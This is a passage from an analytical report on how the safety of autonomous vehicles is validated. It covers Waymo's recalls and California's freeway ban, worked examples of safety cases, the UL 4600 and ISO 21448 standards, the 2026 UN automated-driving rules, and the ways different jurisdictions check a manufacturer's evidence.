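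Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, because the period without citations is long enough to be evidence of a lower rate. Before the fix, Waymo received 12 citations at a rate of about 1.7 a week. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of going 1.8 weeks without one. Showing a 90% reduction with the same confidence takes ten times as long, about 18 school weeks, and March to November contains more than that. But citations undercount violations, because somebody has to record and report each one. The event on 22 September, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, did not lead to a citation.

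Very little is public about how Waymo tested the fix. The company says it released the update "following successful validation", six days after deciding to do so. It doesn't say how many scenarios it tested or whether it used simulation, a test track or held-out cases. The later violations could mean that the tests were too narrow, or that the fix worked and other faults remained.

### Closed freeway lanes

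Waymo had repeated difficulties with freeway construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

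On 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to give remote staff more ways to help. It began to return to freeways on 25 June and finished the update four days later.

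The next recall followed in November. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, a French news article based on an NHTSA document, reports that Waymo robotaxis had entered closed lanes 11 times since 1 October and that the recall covered nearly 4,500 vehicles.

| What Waymo did | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| April: restrictions, then countermeasures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
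| June: new software and operating rules | 11 incidents from 1 October |
| 6 November: changes to where the cars could drive | Three of those 11 incidents, on 9 November |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo on 11 November from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It cited three cars that entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates these events to 5 and 6 November. It isn't clear how the three cars near Burlingame relate to the three incidents on 9 November in the recall count. The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from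 freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo responded that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed the recall for closed lanes, with the remedy still in development, and another for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* explains that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach to validating and refining our technology".

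Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who criticised Waymo over the Santa Monica crash, sees the company's move towards end-to-end learning as the underlying cause. According to Clubic, he thinks the cars have since mishandled subtle details, such as a gap between two cones. This is consistent with the May events, in which cars drove between cones. But Waymo's explanation, that the software gave too much weight to other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, could also apply to many systems that don't use end-to-end learning.

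Waymo's June filing describes what the new software should do but not how it was tested. It also doesn't give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 13 incidents in April and May to compare with the 11 in the autumn. The autumn incidents show that the June measures did not prevent every entry into a closed lane, but not whether Waymo had simulated situations like these, or with what results.

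Waymo's cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). The DMV will lift its order once Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". The DMV has not publicly said how many tests that would take or what failure rate it would accept.

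## What is accepted as adequate evidence: safety cases, standards and law

California's DMV does not specify how safe an ADS must be to pass, and hardly any regulator has set a numerical threshold. Laws and standards mostly describe the required level of safety in words, and a car can meet one description but not another.

### Three descriptions of "safe enough"

The most common description of safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. In ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in car electronics, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances. This definition lets people consider what the developer could have done about the risk, but it gives no limit that a tester could check.

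A positive risk balance is easier to measure. It means that the ADS causes less harm than the human driving it replaces. A paper from BMW Group, Intel, Volkswagen and other companies compares the ADS with the average human driver. The UN rules of June 2026 are stricter and compare it with a competent and careful driver.

These criteria can differ widely. Suppose 97% of the human drivers in the pedestrian example are attentive. They respond after 0.5 s, stop in 16.3 m and hit 1.3 of every 100,000 people who step out. The other 3% are looking at their phones, so they respond a second later, need 28.3 m to stop and hit about 330 per 100,000. The average for all drivers is 11.3 per 100,000, and the distracted 3% cause almost nine tenths of the collisions.

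The car hits 3.2 per 100,000, which is 72% fewer than the average driver but 2.5 times as many as attentive drivers. It therefore has a positive risk balance but isn't as safe as a competent and careful driver. Whether its risk is unreasonable depends partly on how easily the engineers could reduce it. Passing the vans at 10 m/s would take two seconds longer and cut the rate to 0.23, so it would be hard to call 3.2 reasonable on that street.

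Crash records don't identify the competent and careful drivers. A manufacturer therefore has to model such a driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, or list the behaviour people expect from one. Proposed guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows both approaches and doesn't presume that either is better. The manufacturer has to explain its choice, but that choice can determine the result, as NIEON's assumed response time does in the pedestrian example.

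The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on three possible safety standards for Britain: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, or safer than the average human driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. Parliament then put two aims into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer overall.

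### Fewer collisions in total, more for children

Comparing totals can hide a worse outcome for some people. Suppose human drivers hit adults and children at the same rate, a tenth of the people who step out are children, and the car's detector takes 0.4 s longer to recognise a child than an adult. At 12 m/s, the car then needs 22.8 m to stop for a child and 18 m for an adult.

| Who steps out | Share of step-outs | Human drivers: collisions per 100,000 | The car: collisions per 100,000 |
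|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 11.3 | 3.2 |
| Children | 10% | 11.3 | 33.7 |
| Everyone | 100% | 11.3 | 6.2 |

Replacing the human drivers with this car would prevent 45% of all collisions but triple the rate for children. More than half of the people hit would be children, up from a tenth.

Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that reducing net harm is highly desirable but not enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe. Their criteria, all of which a vehicle must meet, include having a positive risk balance, not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, and not driving negligently. A human driver who runs a red light and injures somebody can't escape blame by pointing to a low lifetime crash rate, and a company shouldn't be able to either. Koopman and Widen also expect that overemphasising net harm will reduce public trust in the industry.

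The usual reply is that keeping the car off the road also hurts people. Over a million step-outs, the car would hit 73 fewer adults and 22 more children than human drivers. A regulator who refuses to approve the car in order to protect children therefore accepts 51 more collisions in total. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled this choice more generally and found that, in most scenarios, releasing autonomous cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

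The reply is strong when the only choices are to release the car as it is or to wait, but there are usually others. If the car passed the vans at 10 m/s, its collision rate for children would fall from 33.7 to 2.2 per 100,000, well below the human rate, and the city would keep the benefit for adults. In this case, applying Koopman and Widen's criterion would lead to a better car and make each trip two seconds longer.

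A rule that no group may be worse off is harder to apply with real data. If a tester compares 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse off by luck, assuming the comparisons are independent. The tester has to choose the groups beforehand and collect enough data on each. Waymo's record shows large reductions in injury crashes for both pedestrians and cyclists, with no sign of a shift in risk towards either, but those figures don't separate children from adults.

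### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators required them for offshore oil platforms and railways long before anyone wrote one for an autonomous car.

Suppose the developer in the pedestrian example has to show that its car hits no more than 10 of every 100,000 people who step out, slightly below the human average. At 12 m/s, the simulated rate is 3.2 per 100,000, which is below the limit. But the traffic model is based on only 200 observed step-outs, so the true average distance could be 1.1 m shorter than the measured one, and the standard deviation could be 8.8 m instead of 8 m. If both are true, the rate is 22, so the evidence doesn't support the claim.

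The developer could watch more pedestrians or slow the car down. It lowers the speed past the vans to 10 m/s and writes this safety case:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In dry daylight on this street, at no more than 10 m/s, the car hits at most 10 of every 100,000 people who step out |
| Argument | The car hits someone only if they step out within its stopping distance, and people rarely step out that close |
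| Simulated evidence | The rate is 0.23 per 100,000, or 2.7 with the least favourable traffic model; a wide search finds no other kind of failure |
| Credibility evidence | On a test track, the car stops in 13.3 m, as in the simulator, or in 15 m with worn tyres, which raises the worst-case rate to 5.9 |
| Road evidence | In supervised drives at 10 m/s, 300 people step out and the car hits none; eight of them are closer than 35 m, and the traffic model predicts nine |
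| Remaining doubt | Nobody has observed a step-out closer than 15 m, and the search may have missed a kind of failure |

None of this evidence would be enough alone. By the zero-failure formula, 300 step-outs without a collision show only that the rate is below about 1,000 per 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. The road drives are more useful as a check on the traffic model. Pedestrians might take more risks in front of a slower car. If that had reduced the average distance to 45 m, about 32 of the 300 people would have been closer than 35 m. Only eight were, which is good evidence against such a drop.

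The search result also needs support, which the developer can provide by showing that the same search quickly finds the signpost fault in the old version.

The safety case includes the remaining doubt because an assessor has to decide whether it is acceptable. The assessor may also question the conditions in the claim. Somebody has to make sure that the car slows down beside parked vans, that mechanics replace worn tyres, and that the car responds safely if it starts to rain halfway down the street.

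A complete safety case requires repeating this work for every hazard, and many hazards aren't collisions. HORIBA MIRA's (2023) framework for low-speed automated vehicles includes electric shock, fire, a medical emergency, an assault on board, and injuries to passengers from hard braking or a closing door.

### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers the whole product throughout its life, including maintenance, software updates and any people who help the vehicle remotely. The standard includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each relevant item or justify leaving it out. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test.

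It does require an assessment by people independent of the developers, as well as safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show when a claim is no longer true. In the small safety case, one indicator could be the share of people who step out closer than 35 m. That share is 3% in the traffic model. If the measured share rose to 6%, the developer would have to reconsider the claim, even if the car hadn't hit anyone.

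ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, which engineers call "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO 26262 covers failures such as a broken brake sensor. The signpost fault belongs under ISO 21448 because every part of the car works as built but the software still mistakes distant people for signposts.

ISO 21448 requires developers to look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, then to improve the design or restrict its use. They must also set acceptance criteria and gather evidence that the remaining risk meets them. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The signpost fault was an unknown hazard until the track test revealed it, and a successful repair would make the scenario known and safe. Random drives, searches and road tests all help to reduce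 the number of unknown hazards, but nobody can count how many are left.

Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and both leave the developer to propose how much risk is acceptable.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo's overall criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favaro and colleagues at the company, sets out a dozen narrower criteria for approving new software. Among other things, they cover hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software, cybersecurity, collision avoidance and how often the cars obstruct traffic.

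Simulation contributes most directly to two of them. For collision avoidance, the software has to pass the comparison with NIEON. For predicted collision risk, Waymo simulates new software on a large amount of recorded driving and estimates how often it would crash and how badly. The company already described such "simulated deployments" in 2020. The two kinds of simulation complement each other because the comparison with NIEON doesn't provide a crash rate and recorded driving contains few serious conflicts.

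Senior staff at Waymo review the results and decide whether to approve the release. The company has published its criteria, but not the thresholds for passing them or each release's results. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether a particular release met them. The software behind the school-bus and freeway recalls had presumably gone through this process or an earlier version of it.

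### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) develops technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026, countries meeting there approved two sets of automated driving rules with largely the same technical content. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists them as a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR). They are now UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26.

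Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation, made under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it. These typically include the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. But a GTR, made under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, is a template that each country may choose to turn into law.

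Reports about the start date are misleading. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated this. The legal notice for the Regulation, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. Even then, it won't apply in countries that have objected or have chosen not to apply it yet. (The "one month" may have referred to the time before this notice.)

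The June vote established the GTR with no such waiting period, but the GTR doesn't bind any manufacturer until a country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt all or part of the GTR, or explain in writing why it can't.

The law firm Sidley describes the main requirements in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), based on the January draft of the GTR. The final edits to the UN Regulation dealt mostly with numbering and brackets, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes that they also changed the requirements for fallback behaviour and data recording.

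A manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for identifying risks, approving releases and responding to incidents. It must also arrange regular internal and external audits. An auditor might pick one crash report and check who read it, how soon, and what the company changed as a result. Such an audit can expose a careless organisation, but it can't establish the car's stopping distance.

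The rules also require the manufacturer to show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. An authority can examine whether a simulator suits the claim it supports and ask for demonstrations or more tests. For the small safety case, the authority would want the track measurements of stopping distance and the evidence for the step-out distances, because the simulated rate depends on both.

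Simulation, track tests and road tests all contribute to the evidence. Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests, and the detailed rules for track tests apply when an assessor conducts or requires one. Under a European Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can start from the description of the ADS and the claims in its safety case when choosing scenarios, and can run the tests in simulation if the simulator can handle those scenarios.

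The safety case combines all this and must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The draft's performance requirements are broad (for example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision"), and Sidley notes that none sets a numerical limit.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-related events, and each vehicle must record data that investigators can use. The reporting rules may have gaps. One rule requires a report when a car fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop, when it needs to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, an engineers' association, pointed out in April that this rule didn't cover a car that stopped in an unsafe place. By that reading, the rule might not require a report of a car that stopped on a level crossing.

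Much also depends on guidance that isn't final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after the Regulation is due to take effect. Countries are already discussing amendments. A European Commission paper of 2 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

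### Who checks the evidence

| Place | What a driverless car needs before release | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Compliance with existing vehicle standards, or an exemption | The manufacturer; NHTSA can investigate later |
| California | A permit from the DMV | The manufacturer certifies safety; the DMV grants or withdraws the permit |
| European Union | Type approval | An approval authority or a technical service |
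| United Kingdom | Authorisation under the 2024 Act, once the scheme is in operation | The government |
| China | Government approval | The authorities, under national rules |

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives. Federal oversight mostly begins after release. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency received 517 reports of alleged ADS crashes between June 2025, when its revised reporting order took effect, and the end of that year. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, and NHTSA's follow-up work under it contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

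Cars that don't meet existing standards, for example because they have no manual controls, need an exemption. NHTSA can attach operating conditions to the exemption and revise them as the ADS develops. In March 2026, NHTSA also started work on performance requirements for ADS. By law, these must be objective and practicable, so their test procedures have to let a manufacturer establish whether its vehicle passes. The United States could therefore end up with fixed tests, although it voted for UN rules built around safety cases. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into federal law.

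California requires a permit, but the manufacturer itself certifies that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The DMV can still respond to later events, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

In the European Union, an approval authority or its technical service examines the company's evidence before release. A technical service is a testing organisation that the authority designates and the manufacturer usually pays. The European Union requires documentation showing that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios, and a 2026 amendment keeps the assessment with these bodies.

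The original EU rules of 2022 include a rare numerical guide of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate for 2025. The figure is indicative, and the manufacturer may use another measure. Showing that a system meets this rate by road driving alone would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death, so a manufacturer has to rely on other evidence before release.

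British ministers have not finished the detailed rules under the 2024 Act. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements and Britain to add its own authorisation, operator licensing and supervision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working party in January that China was basing its national regulation on the draft GTR but adding further and more detailed provisions.

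### Persuasive arguments and predictable tests

The UN rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This makes sense because a robotaxi in a city and a truck on a motorway face different dangers, and a set of tests broad enough for both would be enormous. Under a proposal for the guidance, assessors would judge each safety case on its own merits (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to clarify the scope of the GID*).

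However, the people who write a safety case usually want approval, and they choose which evidence to emphasise. In the small safety case, they could report the simulated rate of 0.23 and leave out the worst-case figure of 5.9. Both calculations are correct, but an assessor who saw only 0.23 would think the car had a more than 40-fold margin.

In 2006, a fire on a British Nimrod military aircraft killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case, which missed serious fire hazards. An independent adviser also failed to catch the problems. A safety case is more useful when someone with enough time and access tries to show that its claims are false.

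Fixed tests leave less room for persuasion and make it easier to compare manufacturers. Suppose a regulator drives every car at 12 m/s towards a dummy 20 m ahead. Anyone can repeat the test and publish the results. But the car in the pedestrian example would pass with or without the signpost fault, even though the fault raises its collision rate from 3.2 to 12.0 per 100,000.

Developers can also prepare for a test they know. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Even without intending to cheat, developers who keep fixing whatever fails in the official scenarios could produce a driving policy that does well only on those scenarios. Fixed tests work best for abilities that transfer well beyond the test, such as braking.

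Regulators can use both approaches. Under draft guidance quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor could ask for more test evidence and vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions, including at the limits of the operational design domain. An assessor who moved the dummy from 20 m to 85 m would discover the signpost fault. The developer couldn't train for that exact test without knowing the distance in advance, and could prepare for every distance only by fixing the fault.

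This depends heavily on the assessor's skill. Under the UN Regulation, mutual recognition means that one country's approval can allow a car onto the roads of many others. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to the authorities that receive an approval, Britain's representative replied that it applied only to those that grant one. A weak assessment in one country could therefore affect every country that recognises the approval.

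The assessor also needs access to the physical car. If it brakes less hard than the simulated one, a few stops on a test track would reveal the difference, but trying every step-out distance in the manufacturer's simulator would not.
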